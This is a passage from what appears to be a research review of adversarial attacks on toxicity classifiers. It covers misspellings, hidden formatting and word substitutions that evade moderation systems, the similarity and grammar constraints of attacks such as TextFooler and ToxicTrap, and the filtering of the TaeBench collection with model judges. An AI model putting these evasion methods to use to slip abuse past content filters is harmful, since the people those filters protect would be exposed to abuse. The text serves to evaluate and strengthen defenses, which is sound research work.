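That percentage does not measure how often the text stayed toxic, because the question combined meaning, sound and the ability to evade a filter. The training examples also included instructions to consider whether a person would have written the misspelling. A worker might therefore have given a legible insult a low rating because it looked artificial or seemed unlikely to fool a filter. Workers could also see the original text, which might have raised some ratings.

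The workers were most likely to accept misspellings that use capitals to pick out a second word, as in "repubLIEcans". These misspellings keep all the original letters in place, and Ye and colleagues retained 88.8% of them. Workers rejected more than 30% of the misspellings that drop letters or replace them with symbols. Ye and colleagues suggest that missing letters make the original word harder to recognize, which agrees with the reading experiments on replaced letters.

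More than a fifth of the sentences failed even though every misspelling came from real online text. A misspelling that makes sense in one comment may not when software puts it in another. Ye and colleagues note that the method for finding misspellings can also mistake two ordinary words that sound alike, such as "maim" and "mam", for versions of each other.

Nobody rated the toxicity of the misspelled sentences, which kept the labels of the original comments. Perspective API's accuracy on these sentences fell from 81.4% to 67.2% after the misspellings were added. Every additional miss counts as a classifier mistake in those figures. Most probably were, since the workers had accepted the misspellings as substitutes for the original words, but the study doesn't show how many.

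Readability checks also don't establish whether altered text is still toxic. For *Exploring Multimodal Challenges in Toxic Chinese Detection* (2025), four native speakers rated how understandable each altered sentence was, from 1 to 5, and the researchers discarded anything below 3, leaving 20,087 texts covering eight kinds of alteration. The annotators also confirmed that a language model had correctly identified the toxic words in 98.6% of the originals, but that check covered only the sentences before they were altered.

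### Finding abuse hidden by formatting

The moderation systems that Yang and colleagues tested missed nearly all of the harmful messages hidden by visual formatting. A two-round study with 370 participants examined whether people would see these messages.

In the first round, 120 people made paired comparisons, which reduced 108 formats to the 21 they recognized most easily. In the second round, 250 other people read texts in those formats one at a time, reported how much of the message they recognized and typed what they had seen.

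On average, participants said they fully recognized the message 83% of the time. The researchers corrected this to 80% after checking the typed answers. Participants had made errors in both directions, which partly cancelled out in the average. Across the 21 formats, the corrected rate ranged from 72% to 92%.

The 80% rate applies to the formats that did best in the first round, where readers had chosen some of the rejected formats less than 20% of the time. It is also a rate of full recognition. A reader who spots only the most offensive word in a message has still seen abuse, so the share of texts in which readers noticed something harmful may be higher.

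Participants also knew that they were looking for harmful language. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made participants more vigilant, and describe their rates as performance under "informed and attentive conditions". The false-alarm rate was about 3% in their separate surveys of benign text, so participants were probably not just imagining harm everywhere.

A low false-alarm rate doesn't remove the effect of the warning, however, because people searching for hidden messages can find more of them without raising more false alarms. In the second round, every text contained a hidden message, so participants could also learn to expect one. The recognition rate among people scrolling through reviews is probably lower than 80%, but the study gives no way to estimate how much lower.

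### Comparing the studies

The best way to estimate how often perturbed text stays toxic would be to have readers judge the toxicity of texts that had fooled a classifier, alongside the unaltered originals. Li and colleagues came closest, but they combined the results with those for film reviews. Kurita and colleagues asked readers about toxicity and included unaltered originals, but did not limit their sample to texts that had fooled a classifier. Asthana and colleagues used such texts and asked about toxicity, but did not include the originals for comparison.

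Yang and colleagues measured recognition without first selecting texts that had evaded a classifier. Such selection could have changed the results a lot in Kurita and colleagues' study, but it would have changed little in Yang and colleagues' study because nearly all of the formatted messages evaded the systems they tested.

| Study | What readers judged | Main result | Only successful attacks? | Comparison text | Main weakness |
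|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Toxic or not; positive or negative | Original label for 94.9% of altered texts and 95.5% of unaltered ones | Yes | Unaltered texts | No separate result for toxicity |
| Kurita and colleagues | Degree of toxicity | Unaltered version rated more toxic for 14% of comments | No | Unaltered versions | Too small to exclude a moderate loss |
| Asthana and colleagues | Toxicity from 1 to 5 | About 81% of altered abusive texts still toxic | Yes | None | High ratings could reflect habit |
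| Le and colleagues | Which version keeps the meaning better | ANTHRO preferred to TextBugger 75% to 82% of the time | Yes, for both attacks | Original shown with both versions | No rate for either attack alone |
| Ye and colleagues | Whether a misspelling can replace the word | 78.4% accepted | No | Original shown with the altered version | Toxicity assumed from the original label |
| Yang and colleagues | Whether hidden abuse is recognizable | 80% fully recognized after checking | No | Benign texts in separate surveys | Readers knew to look for abuse |

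## Similarity and grammar constraints inside the attack

An attack may try dozens of altered versions of a text before one gets past the classifier, so human readers can't judge each version while the attack runs. Attacks instead use automatic constraints that compare the altered text with the original or check its grammar, but none of the common constraints measures toxicity.

### The rules and their formulas

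The most common substitute for a reader is a sentence encoder, which turns each text into a long list of numbers. You can picture the list as an arrow pointing in some direction. The smaller the angle θ between two arrows, the more similar the texts are supposed to be. Cosine similarity is

cos θ = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖).

Here u and v are the two encodings, u · v is the sum of the products of their matching entries, and ‖u‖ is the length of u. The result is 1 if the arrows point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. *Universal Sentence Encoder* (2018), the paper behind the encoder that most of these attacks use, converts the cosine into an angular similarity:

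sim(u, v) = 1 − arccos(cos θ) / π.

Two vectors at right angles have an angular similarity of 0.5 but a cosine similarity of 0, so a threshold means little unless you know which measure it uses. An angular similarity of 0.84 corresponds to a cosine similarity of about 0.88.

Word similarity is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the old word and the new one. Edit distance is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other. Some attacks also limit the share of words that may change, or require a new word to have the same part of speech as the old one. A grammar checker such as LanguageTool checks the text against thousands of hand-written rules. TextAttack's *Attack Recipes CommandLine Use* also lists a perplexity limit for the Alzantot attack. Perplexity measures how unlikely the wording is under a language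 model.

### Where the thresholds come from

Zhu and colleagues list the rules for the attacks they ran on toxic text.

| Attack | Edits | Sentence similarity | Other rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicTrap (20 versions) | Characters and words | Angular, above 0.84 | Under 10% of words changed; same part of speech in some versions |
| A2T | Words | Cosine, above 0.9 (a different encoder) | Under 10% of words changed; same part of speech |
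| TextFooler | Words | Angular, above 0.84 | Word similarity above 0.5; same part of speech |
| TextBugger | Characters and words | Cosine, above 0.8 | – |
| DeepWordBug | Characters | – | Edit distance below 30 |
| PWWS | Words | – | – |

All six also leave very common words such as "the" alone.

ToxicTrap's threshold of 0.84 probably comes from a mistake in TextFooler's code. According to a comment in TextAttack's code, TextFooler's programmers forgot to divide the angle by π when calculating similarity. Their minimum of 0.5 therefore limited the angle to 0.5 radians, or about 29 degrees, instead of 90 degrees. TextAttack reproduces this stricter limit with a threshold of 1 − 0.5/π, or about 0.841, and ToxicTrap runs on TextAttack with the same encoder and cut-off. According to the same comments, the TextFooler paper gives a minimum word similarity of 0.7, but the released code used 0.5.

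Other settings in TextAttack's version of TextFooler weaken the sentence check. This version encodes only a 15-word window around the change and skips the check for texts shorter than 15 words. The abusive tweets that Asthana and colleagues attacked averaged 14 words, so a tweet of average length would get no sentence check.

The code also compares each new version with the previous one instead of with the seed text, so small differences can accumulate. *Are Classes Clusters?* (2021) notes that angular distance obeys the triangle inequality, so the total angle after several changes can't exceed the sum of the separate angles. This guarantee is weak here because three changes within the same window, each of up to 0.5 radians, can add up to 1.5 radians (86 degrees), where the cosine is only 0.07.

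### One word among many

One version of the Universal Sentence Encoder averages the vectors of words and word pairs and passes the result through a simple neural network, as *Are Classes Clusters?* describes. A simplified version of this shows why one decisive word can have little effect on the score. Suppose an encoder only averages word vectors, every vector has length 1, and unrelated words are at right angles. If an attack replaces one word out of n with an unrelated word, the other n − 1 vectors stay the same, and

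cos θ = (n − 1) / n.

| Words in the text | Cosine | Angular similarity | Above 0.84? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.80 | No |
| 9 | 0.89 | 0.85 | Yes |
| 15 | 0.93 | 0.88 | Yes |
| 50 | 0.98 | 0.94 | Yes |

In this model, an attack could replace the only insult in a nine-word sentence with a completely unrelated word and still meet ToxicTrap's similarity threshold. Changing 10% of the words always leaves a cosine of 0.9, or an angular similarity of 0.86, so any edit within ToxicTrap's limit on changed words would pass the similarity check.

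Real encoders can learn to give "idiot" more weight than "the", and the vectors of real words are rarely at right angles. But a general-purpose encoder has to represent the topic, people and events in a sentence as well as its rudeness, so we have no reason to expect an insult to dominate the similarity score.

Misspellings can cause the opposite error. A sentence encoder may fail to recognise a misspelled word, just as a classifier can.

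Take the sentence "Some idiot at the council approved this plan." One altered version changes "idiot" to "expert", and another misspells it as "idoit". Suppose that "expert" has a cosine of 0.5 with "idiot", because both words describe people, and that the encoder treats "idoit" as unrelated to anything. Seven of the eight words are unchanged, so the simplified model gives

"expert": cos θ = (7 + 0.5) / 8 = 0.938, angular similarity 0.887

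"idoit": cos θ = (7 + 0) / 8 = 0.875, angular similarity 0.839.

A threshold of 0.84 accepts the harmless sentence and rejects the insulting one. Most of the other rules don't help.

| Rule | "Some expert…" (harmless) | "Some idoit…" (still an insult) |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence similarity above 0.84 | Accepted | Rejected |
| Same part of speech | Accepted | Depends on how the software tags an unknown word |
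| Grammar and spelling check | Accepted | Rejected |
| Share of words changed | 1 in 8 | 1 in 8 |
| Edit distance | 5 | 2 |

Only edit distance favours the insulting version, and it fails on other sentences. For example, "you are an idiot" is two edits away from "you are no idiot" but three away from "you are an idiiiiot". DeepWordBug's limit of 30 edits is too loose to constrain a short comment, since changing "incompetent idiots" to "capable geeks" takes at most 17.

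An attack is also likely to find any errors in its rules, because it keeps trying candidates until one passes the rules and fools the classifier. If one in fifty substitutes is harmless but passes the rules anyway, an attack that tries fifty substitutes has about a 64% chance of finding at least one.

### Resetting the thresholds from readers' judgments

Morris and colleagues tested whether the usual thresholds match what readers accept. They ran TextFooler and the Alzantot attack on film and business reviews, and sampled 100 successful examples from each attack on each data set. Ten workers rated whether the changes in each example preserved the meaning. TextFooler averaged 3.28 and Alzantot 2.70, both below the required 4. In one example, the attack changed a critic's "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike".

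LanguageTool found more errors in the altered version than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's texts and 32% of Alzantot's. Some were errors that people rarely make. Wrong verb forms after words like "can't", as in "can't compares", appeared 328 times in the altered texts and 25 times in the originals.

The researchers then reset TextFooler's similarity thresholds. First, workers judged whether replacing one word with another would generally preserve the meaning of a sentence. Based on their answers, the researchers raised the minimum word similarity from 0.5 to 0.9. Next, they generated texts at five thresholds for sentence similarity, from 0.95 to 0.99, and collected ten ratings for each of 100 texts per threshold. At a cosine threshold of 0.98, workers on average agreed that the text kept its meaning. The researchers measured sentence similarity with a different encoder from TextFooler's,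 so the two attacks' sentence thresholds aren't directly comparable. The new attack's texts also had to pass LanguageTool's grammar check.

| Data set | Meaning rating, before and after | Success rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 3.41 → 4.06 | 85.0% → 13.9% |
| Yelp business reviews | 3.05 → 3.94 | 93.2% → 5.3% |
| Rotten Tomatoes sentences | 3.37 → 4.18 | 86.6% → 10.6% |

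The attack's success rate fell from over 80% to under 20% on all three, although the Yelp texts still averaged slightly below 4 for meaning. It fell just as steeply on two datasets of sentence pairs used to test logical inference, but nobody rated those texts.

The word-similarity threshold accounted for most of the fall in the attack's success rate. When Morris and colleagues removed only that threshold, the success rate on Yelp rose from 5.3% to 74.6%. Removing only the sentence-similarity threshold raised it to 22.9%, and removing only the grammar check raised it to 5.8%.

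Some of the lost successes were valid, because a strict rule rejects good edits along with bad ones. In one example, TextFooler changes "a passable date film" to "a presentable date film". The meaning is almost the same, but the stricter attack found no acceptable edit for that sentence.

For toxicity, the new thresholds are probably too strict in some cases and too loose in others. They would probably reject replacing "idiots" with "crooks" and might accept replacing "gob" with "mouth". The fall was also measured on reviews, using a question about meaning, so its size is weak evidence of how many altered insults are still insults.

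The method should carry over better than the numbers. Before running the attack, researchers could ask workers whether replacing one word with another keeps the insult, and plot the answers against word similarity. If pairs with the same similarity score got very different answers, no threshold would work.

### Looser rules that looked like a better search

The paper that introduced TextFooler reported a higher success rate than the Alzantot attack had achieved. The improvement could have come from a better search method or from looser constraints, since TextFooler set the minimum word similarity at 0.5 and Alzantot set it at 0.75. To separate the two explanations, Morris and colleagues ran both search methods under the same constraints on the Rotten Tomatoes sentences.

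| Constraints | TextFooler's search | Alzantot's search |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler's original rules | 91.1% | 95.0% |
| The stricter rules | 10.6% | 12.0% |

Alzantot's search did better both times, so TextFooler's apparent advantage came from its looser rules. However, TextFooler's search used only 77 queries per text under its original rules, while Alzantot's used 3,226.

This result applies directly to toxicity even though the text was film reviews, because it depends on how researchers compare attacks, not on how readers judge a film. If a new attack on a toxicity classifier changes both the search method and the constraints, a higher success rate might only mean that it removes the abuse from the text more often.

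### Constraints and the labels readers give

Morris and colleagues asked about meaning, whereas Dyrmishi and colleagues asked readers to label the text, which is closer to what matters for toxicity. Dyrmishi and colleagues also used reviews, none longer than 50 words, and their results differ greatly between attacks.

| Attack | Original label kept | Meaning preserved (1–4) | Readers saw new grammar errors |
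|---|---|---|---|
| IGA | 87.5% | 2.58 | 47.0% |
| Kuleshov | 86.8% | 2.09 | 43.9% |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 2.47 | 50.5% |
| FGA (a faster Alzantot) | 84.2% | 2.67 | 34.5% |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 2.09 | 48.0% |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 2.07 | 55.4% |
| PSO | 63.5% | 1.99 | 39.1% |
| BAE | 55.4% | 1.70 | 29.0% |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 1.70 | 16.4% |

TextFooler's texts kept their label 86% of the time, though readers gave them a mediocre rating for preserving meaning. This is further evidence that the strict thresholds discard many texts that readers would still label correctly.

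Neither good grammar nor a sentence similarity rule ensured that text kept its original label. CLARE, which takes its substitutes from a language model, introduced the fewest errors that readers noticed, but its output kept the label only slightly more than half the time. TextAttack lists a cosine similarity rule for BAE and no special constraints for PWWS, yet PWWS kept the label far more often. The source of the substitutes, a language model for BAE and a thesaurus for PWWS, may matter more than any rule applied afterwards.

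Dyrmishi and colleagues included texts with up to 40% of their words altered and found that the share of words changed had no measurable effect on whether readers gave the original label. Heavily altered texts did seem less clear and more suspicious to readers. Limiting the share of changed words may therefore make text clearer and less suspicious without making it more valid, as you would expect if the label often depends on one or two words.

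Readers also found grammar errors in more of the altered texts than software did. LanguageTool flagged errors in 17.7% of them, while readers who saw a text on its own reported errors in 38.9%. Chiang and Lee found that the checker misses most wrong verb forms in news stories. It should miss them in toxic text too, since it applies the same rules, but this matters less there. A checker that also flags spelling will reject many misspelled insults that readers understand easily.

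The differences between attacks are unlikely to carry over to abusive text, where Asthana and colleagues found a gap of only two points between TextFooler and BAE, compared with 30 points here.

### People doing the attack's job

Researchers can also test the rules by replacing them with people who understand the text. Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, asked 43 crowdworkers to fool a film-review classifier by replacing single words while preserving meaning and grammar. After each change, the workers saw how the classifier's prediction had moved. The researchers also ran four automatic attacks on the same 170 reviews, and other people then rated the sentiment of every version.

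| Who chose the words | Success rate | Sentiment kept, classifier fooled | Sentiment kept, classifier not fooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 48.8% | 58% | 90% |
| Alzantot (faster version) | 38.2% | 86% | 98% |
| BAE | 43.0% | 82% | 97% |
| TextFooler | 99.4% | 93% | Only one text |
| PSO | 100% | 82% | No texts |

Even workers who understood the instruction to preserve a review's sentiment broke it in 42% of the cases where they fooled the classifier. The last two columns show that when workers failed to fool it, the review had kept its sentiment 90% of the time. This suggests that selecting the versions that fool the classifier also selects those that lost their original sentiment, because a fairly accurate classifier will often change its answer when the sentiment really has changed. Some of the gap may instead come from the reviews themselves, since a strongly worded review makes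 it harder to fool the classifier and is also less likely to lose its sentiment when edited.

This selection effect should occur with toxicity too, because it comes from choosing texts by the classifier's output. The 58% figure probably won't carry over, though, because a crowdworker trying to finish a task gains nothing if the review still sounds negative, whereas someone sending abuse wants the message to stay insulting. The workers also needed only about 11 queries per sentiment-preserving success, compared with 515 for TextFooler, so a person with access to a classifier's scores doesn't need thousands of attempts.

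BAE kept 82% of labels in the study by Mozes and colleagues, compared with 55% in the study by Dyrmishi and colleagues, possibly because the reviews Mozes and colleagues used were full-length. In one review, TextFooler changed "the dullest movies" to "the neatest movies", and raters still gave it the most negative score possible, presumably because of the rest of the text. Mozes and colleagues also left out texts with an exactly neutral average rating, which would raise their figures.

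### Rules built from readers' complaints

Morris and colleagues adjusted existing thresholds, but researchers can also look for edits that readers dislike and write new rules against them. In *Some Odd Adversarial Perturbations and the Notion of Adversarial Closeness*, Tonni, Faustini and Dras (2025) asked workers to rate pairs of original and altered texts, with the changed words in colour, from 1 (very close) to 5 (very different). Most of the texts were customer reviews that TextFooler had altered to fool a classifier that predicts the writer's gender, and the rest were film reviews.

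The researchers examined three kinds of odd edit in 1,800 pairs of customer reviews. Pairs in which a name was replaced, as when "the us and china" became "the us and porcelain", had an average rating of 3.12, compared with 2.82 overall. Neither words in the wrong grammatical form nor words from another language had a statistically significant effect. Together the three kinds of edit explained less than 1% of the variation in ratings.

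Tonni and colleagues nonetheless turned all three into constraints and reran the attack on the 449 texts that workers had rated 4 or 5. New ratings were better for 247 of them, and the average across all 1,800 fell from 2.82 to 2.54. Both figures overstate the benefit. Texts chosen for their bad ratings tend to get better ratings the second time even if nothing has changed, especially when most have a single rating and workers often disagree. The researchers had no group of unchanged texts to measure this effect. They also kept the new version only where its rating had improved, so the average couldn't get worse.

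These rules would work poorly for toxicity. Changing the name in "Sword is an imbecile" redirects the insult without removing it, and an insult in the wrong grammatical form is usually still an insult. In this study, similarity to the original also has no fixed relation to the label, the author's gender, because readers can't tell from a review whether an edit has changed it. Rules for toxicity would have to start from edits that readers say removed the abuse.

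### ToxicTrap's rules on toxic text

ToxicTrap applies the usual similarity and grammar constraints to toxic text. Bespalov and colleagues compared many versions of it on two classifiers of Wikipedia comments and one of offensive tweets. They judged the versions by success rate, number of queries and a few printed examples, but didn't collect ratings from readers.

Requiring replacement words to have the same part of speech barely changed the attack's success rate on the tweets, from 72.4% to 72.2%. The researchers still recommend the rule, partly because of the tweet about an arena tour. Without the rule, ToxicTrap replaced the swear word with "bollocks", which is ungrammatical in that position. With the rule, it chose "lousy", which improved the grammar but removed the profanity, since "bollocks" is a swear word and "lousy" isn't.

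The number of substitutes mattered much more. These results are for word replacements alone, with candidates from a word embedding.

| Nearest words the attack may use | Success on tweets | Success on Wikipedia comments (toxic or benign) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 33.7% | 86.0% |
| 20 | 66.7% | 96.8% |
| 50 | 70.0% | 98.4% |

Bespalov and colleagues recommend considering 20 candidate substitutes for each word, because going to 50 nearly doubles the queries on tweets for a small gain. Moving from 5 to 20 doubles the success rate on tweets, but it does so by admitting words that are further from the original. Some of the extra successes probably use good substitutes that ranked sixth or seventh, while others probably use words that no longer insult anyone, and the success rate counts both.

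ToxicTrap is also supposed to change less than 10% of the words, but on tweets it changed about 19% on average. A limit that always allows one replacement would explain part of this, because replacing one word in a five-word tweet changes 20% of it. It wouldn't explain the sentence about capable geeks, where the attack replaced two of the nine words.

These details also affect attempts to strengthen classifiers. Bespalov and colleagues retrained the tweet classifier on ToxicTrap's output, giving each altered text the toxic label of its seed text. The attack's success rate fell from 72% to 11%, and the share of words it changed rose from 19% to 33%. If the training examples included harmless ones, such as the tweet about "some wild arena tour", part of the improvement may have come from teaching the classifier to flag harmless text. The retrained classifier did as well as before on ordinary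 tweets, so any increase in false positives was probably limited to text that resembles the attack's output.

Two-thirds of Zhu and colleagues' unfiltered output came from ToxicTrap. The 88.5% toxicity rate for that output is based on 200 texts, so its 95% confidence interval is roughly 83% to 92%. Output can therefore stay mostly toxic under the usual rules, at least for these attacks and seed texts. The figure doesn't show that the rules keep it toxic, because it pools 25 attack recipes, including PWWS, which has no special constraints. To test whether they do, researchers would have to run one attack on the same toxic comments with and without each rule, and have readers judge the successful attacks from both.

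## Filtering attack output with classifiers and language models

Constraints inside an attack have to be fast because they run on every candidate. After the attack, researchers can use slower checks that test directly for toxicity instead of similarity to the seed text. Zhu and colleagues did this on a large scale to build TaeBench, a collection of altered toxic texts for testing and retraining classifiers. They ran the output of their 25 attack recipes through a series of filters and had people rate a sample of what remained after each filter.

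### From 936,742 texts to 264,672

The first filter removed exact duplicates, which made up almost half the pool. LanguageTool then removed texts with grammatical errors, such as a verb that doesn't match its noun. The third filter was a version of BERT that Zhu and colleagues had trained on human ratings to recognise unnatural text. The last filter kept a text only if two models both classified it as toxic.

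| Filter | Texts left | Share removed | Rated toxic | Rated natural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 936,742 | – | 88.53% | 79.63% |
| Duplicates | 475,248 | 49.3% | 88.78% | 81.63% |
| Grammar | 425,048 | 10.6% | 88.71% | 80.90% |
| Naturalness | 401,782 | 5.5% | 87.97% | 85.25% |
| Toxicity judges | 264,672 | 34.1% | 94.17% | 85.99% |

The first three filters left the toxicity rate almost unchanged, which is no surprise, since none of them checks for toxicity.

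The naturalness model removed 32% of the texts derived from tweets but only 2% of those derived from Wikipedia comments. Edits may do more damage to a short tweet, or the model may misclassify informal writing as machine damage. Either way, texts derived from tweets made up 13.7% of the raw pool but only 8.8% of the finished collection.

### Instructions for the raters

The raters were an in-house team in the United States. Three people rated each sampled text for toxicity and three rated it for naturalness. For toxicity, raters answered the question "Is this prompt toxic?" Their instructions were to answer yes if the text contained or requested toxic material, and to apply the supplied definition even if their own idea of toxicity was broader or narrower.

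The form's worked example is a request for sex advice, and the correct answer is "yes, toxic", although Zhu and colleagues describe the request as non-explicit. "Toxic" therefore covers much more here than insults. If an edit removes the insult from a crude tweet but leaves a sexual remark, the raters should still call the tweet toxic. Zhu and colleagues don't break the ratings down by type of toxicity, so the share of texts that are still abusive towards someone could be lower than 88.53%.

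A label stood if all three raters agreed, and a fourth person settled any disagreement. This sounds stricter than a majority vote, but it gives the same odds. Let p be the share of readers who would call a text toxic, and suppose the adjudicator is just another reader. The three raters all say "toxic" with probability p³, and they disagree with probability 3p(1 − p). The chance of a toxic label is then

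p³ + 3p(1 − p) × p = p³ + 3p²(1 − p),

which is exactly the chance that at least two of three readers say "toxic".

Under the naturalness question, the form included a suggestion that raters who found a text hard to understand look ahead to a later question, which showed the original. If the toxicity raters used the same form, hindsight bias may have helped them recognise insults that an ordinary reader would miss, making the toxicity rates somewhat too high.

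### How accurate were the toxicity judges?

One of the two judges was Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small general-purpose language model. Its prompt gave five worked examples and asked whether a new passage contained "rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language". This wording is close to Perspective's definition of toxicity, but the raters used a different one. A polite request for sexual material is toxic under the raters' definition but may not be under the prompt's. Mistral's accuracy was 76%.

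The other judge was ToxiGen-RoBERTa, an existing toxicity classifier that Zhu and colleagues trained further on human-labeled attack output. Its F1 score was 93.8% on 611 texts held back for testing. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged texts that are toxic) with recall (the share of toxic texts that the model flags).

These scores look respectable until you compare them with a judge that calls everything toxic. The published figures for ToxiGen-RoBERTa fit a test set of 548 toxic texts and 63 non-toxic ones. Flagging all 611 would give

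F1 = (2 × 548) / (2 × 548 + 63) = 94.6%,

which is slightly better than the trained model managed. The same figures allow a reconstruction of what the extra training changed.

| ToxiGen-RoBERTa | Toxic texts it would keep (of 548) | Non-toxic texts it would keep (of 63) |
|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 307 | 14 |
| After further training | 509 | 28 |

The extra training saved about 200 toxic texts from rejection, but it also doubled the number of harmless texts that got through. The trained model would keep 44% of the harmless texts that the filter is meant to remove. Mistral may compare even worse with a trivial judge that always answers "toxic", which would have been right about 90% of the time if Mistral's test texts were also about 90% toxic.

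The naturalness model has the same problem. Its scores are consistent with a test set of 476 natural and 117 unnatural texts, in which it would keep 71 of the unnatural ones. Since most attack output is already toxic and natural, F1 mostly rewards a filter for keeping texts. The share of bad texts it catches is a much more useful measure.

### What the filtering gained and lost

The toxicity rate rose by 5.64 percentage points between the raw pool and the finished collection. Zhu and colleagues write that they sampled 200 texts at each step. At that sample size, the 95% confidence interval for the gain is 0.2 to 11.1 points, so filtering probably helped, but perhaps by very little. Naturalness rose by 6.36 points, with an interval of −1.0 to 13.7.

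The samples can't have contained exactly 200 texts, though, because every percentage would then be a multiple of 0.5, and none of the ten ratings in the table is. The smallest sample that gives 88.53% is 218 texts, 193 of them toxic. The true sample sizes are unknown, but using 218 texts for the first step and about as many for the last barely changes the interval.

The ratings also allow a rough estimate of how many of the texts discarded by the toxicity judges were toxic. Before filtering, about 353,000 of the 401,782 texts were toxic (87.97%). Afterwards, about 249,000 of the remaining 264,672 were (94.17%). The judges therefore discarded 137,110 texts, of which about 104,000 (76%) were toxic. Sampling error makes this estimate imprecise, but the lower end of the 95% interval is still about 61%.

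Mistral probably caused most of this. In its own test, ToxiGen-RoBERTa rejected only 7% of the toxic texts, whereas the two judges together rejected about 29%. Requiring both judges to label a text toxic filters out more harmless text, but it also discards any toxic text that either one misclassifies.

There are good reasons to think the 104,000 valid texts lost were not a random selection. That matters more than the number lost, since 264,672 texts remain.

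### Examples that fool the judge as well

The judge is itself a toxicity classifier, so some edits will fool both it and the classifier under attack. The filter then discards a toxic text as benign. The texts that remain are ones that at least some models can still classify as toxic, so filtering can remove benign texts from a collection but also make the remaining toxicity easier to detect.

Suppose an attack produces 1,000 altered texts, all still toxic, and a moderation system misses 300. The judge keeps 90% of the texts that the system catches but only 50% of those that it misses. That leaves 630 caught and 150 missed, so the system's miss rate on the filtered set is 19% instead of 30%. Since every text the filter removed was toxic, the lower rate makes the system look better than it is.

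This may help explain why OpenAI's moderation service missed slightly fewer of the altered Wikipedia comments than of the unaltered ones. One possible reason is that the original comments were blatantly toxic, but the judges may also have discarded many of the texts that the service would have missed.

NeMo Guardrails, a moderation toolkit that used GPT-3.5 Turbo in this test, had the lowest miss rate on the altered comments, at 8.94%. GPT-3.5 Turbo is a prompted general-purpose language model, much like the Mistral judge, so the filter may have lowered the toolkit's miss rate. But NeMo Guardrails also flagged 60% of a set of altered Wikipedia comments that the judges had labelled benign, so it may just flag more comments of every kind.

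Those benign comments came from a second experiment, which gives a stronger hint. Zhu and colleagues ran the attacks in reverse, altering harmless texts until a classifier labelled them toxic. Of the 40,386 texts that passed the grammar and naturalness filters, the toxicity filter accepted only 4,193 (10%) as benign. Some of the rejected texts probably did gain an insult, since an attack aimed at a toxic label will favour rude words. Others may be harmless texts that both the judges and the classifier mistook for toxic. Nobody has published human ratings of these texts, so the proportions are unknown.

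Tang and Qu (2026), in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, measured this kind of bias directly, though in tests of grammar. Each test item is a pair of sentences, only one of which is supposed to be acceptable, and a language model passes if it gives that one the higher probability. The researchers had three recent language models check English and Quebec French items that 12 to 21 people had already judged, then tested ten smaller models on the items.

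Among items whose labels most people supported, the ten models scored 18.9 points lower on those the main filter had rejected than on those it had accepted. Removing everything the filter rejected raised the models' average accuracy by 5.6 points, while removing the same number of random items made no difference. The filter removed 426 items from the French set, but only 85 of them had labels that people didn't support. So 80% of the discarded items were good, close to the 76% estimated for TaeBench.

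Some of the 18.9-point gap reflects item difficulty rather than a bias that models share. Items that a single human judge rejected were also harder for the models, by 13.7 points. But in a like-for-like comparison, the gap was larger for every language-model filter than for one human judge. The size of the effect may be quite different for toxicity, but the mechanism should carry over, because it requires only that the judge and the tested classifiers make some of the same mistakes.

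Filtering hardly changed the ranking of the ten models, with at most 2 of the 45 pairs swapping places. If toxicity classifiers behave similarly, a filtered collection may still show which classifier is best while making all of them look too good.

### Why high agreement can hide a poor judge

Tang and Qu's other main finding is that a judge can agree with people on most items and still miss most of the bad ones. When language models chose the better sentence in each English pair, they agreed with the majority of human judges 94% to 95% of the time, compared with 93% for a panel of five people. Yet the models caught only 9% to 20% of the items with bad labels, while a single person caught 47%. Only about one item in twenty was bad, so a judge that accepted nearly everything would agree with people nearly all the time.

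*Beyond Consensus* (2025), unrelated to the paper of the same title on annotators, found the same pattern when language models checked feedback on students' programs. The models recognised more than 96% of the valid feedback but less than 25% of the invalid feedback, so they overestimated how good the feedback was.

A toxicity judge with those rates would be nearly useless on attack output. If 88% of the texts were toxic, the judge would keep 96% of the toxic ones and 75% of the harmless ones, so the toxic share of the texts it kept would rise only to about 90%. Anyone who uses a model as a judge should therefore report both the share of toxic texts the judge keeps and the share of harmless texts it removes.

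### Can language models read disguised abuse?

How much an automated judge biases the results depends on whether it can process text that people can read. Language models do well on normally spelled text. *Evaluating Text Style Transfer* (2025) compared models' toxicity scores with human ratings of toxic texts rewritten to be polite, in nine languages. GPT-4.1 mini's scores tracked the human ratings well in all nine, and a purpose-built classifier beat the language models only in Chinese.

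Language models can also do well at judging whether adversarially altered text keeps its meaning. In *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026), a model and two people judged this for 150 altered texts. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The model scored 0.68 with one person and 0.64 with the other, and the two people scored 0.63 with each other. The model therefore agreed with each person about as well as they agreed with each other. But a judge of meaning can still be wrong about toxicity, as with "underqualified people".

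The evidence on disguised spelling is less encouraging. In *Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) disguised Korean sentences with sound-alike spellings, look-alike characters, foreign scripts, reordered syllables and added symbols, using two to four methods per sentence. A multilingual classifier they trained on ordinary Korean had an F1 score of 95% on ordinary sentences and 54% on disguised ones. Training it on disguised sentences raised its score on them to 90%.

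Three native speakers then tried to restore the original wording of 500 disguised sentences. They averaged 82 out of 100 on a measure of overlapping character sequences. Qwen2.5, a language model that Lee and colleagues had trained for the task, scored 36. GPT-4.1 scored 53 in a similar test after seeing five examples. So people could read disguises that the models could not, and a model judge would discard valid examples in such cases. However, these disguises are heavier than most attacks need, and nobody rated the toxicity of the disguised sentences, which kept the labels of the originals.

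A judge can also mistake too much harmless text for disguised toxic text. *Exploring Multimodal Challenges in Toxic Chinese Detection* tried to improve GPT-4o mini by showing it examples of altered toxic text and by training it on them. The model still didn't fully understand the alterations, and it often started flagging normal text as toxic. A judge like this would let through a lot of harmless text along with the valid examples, much as ToxiGen-RoBERTa let through twice as many harmless texts after extra training.

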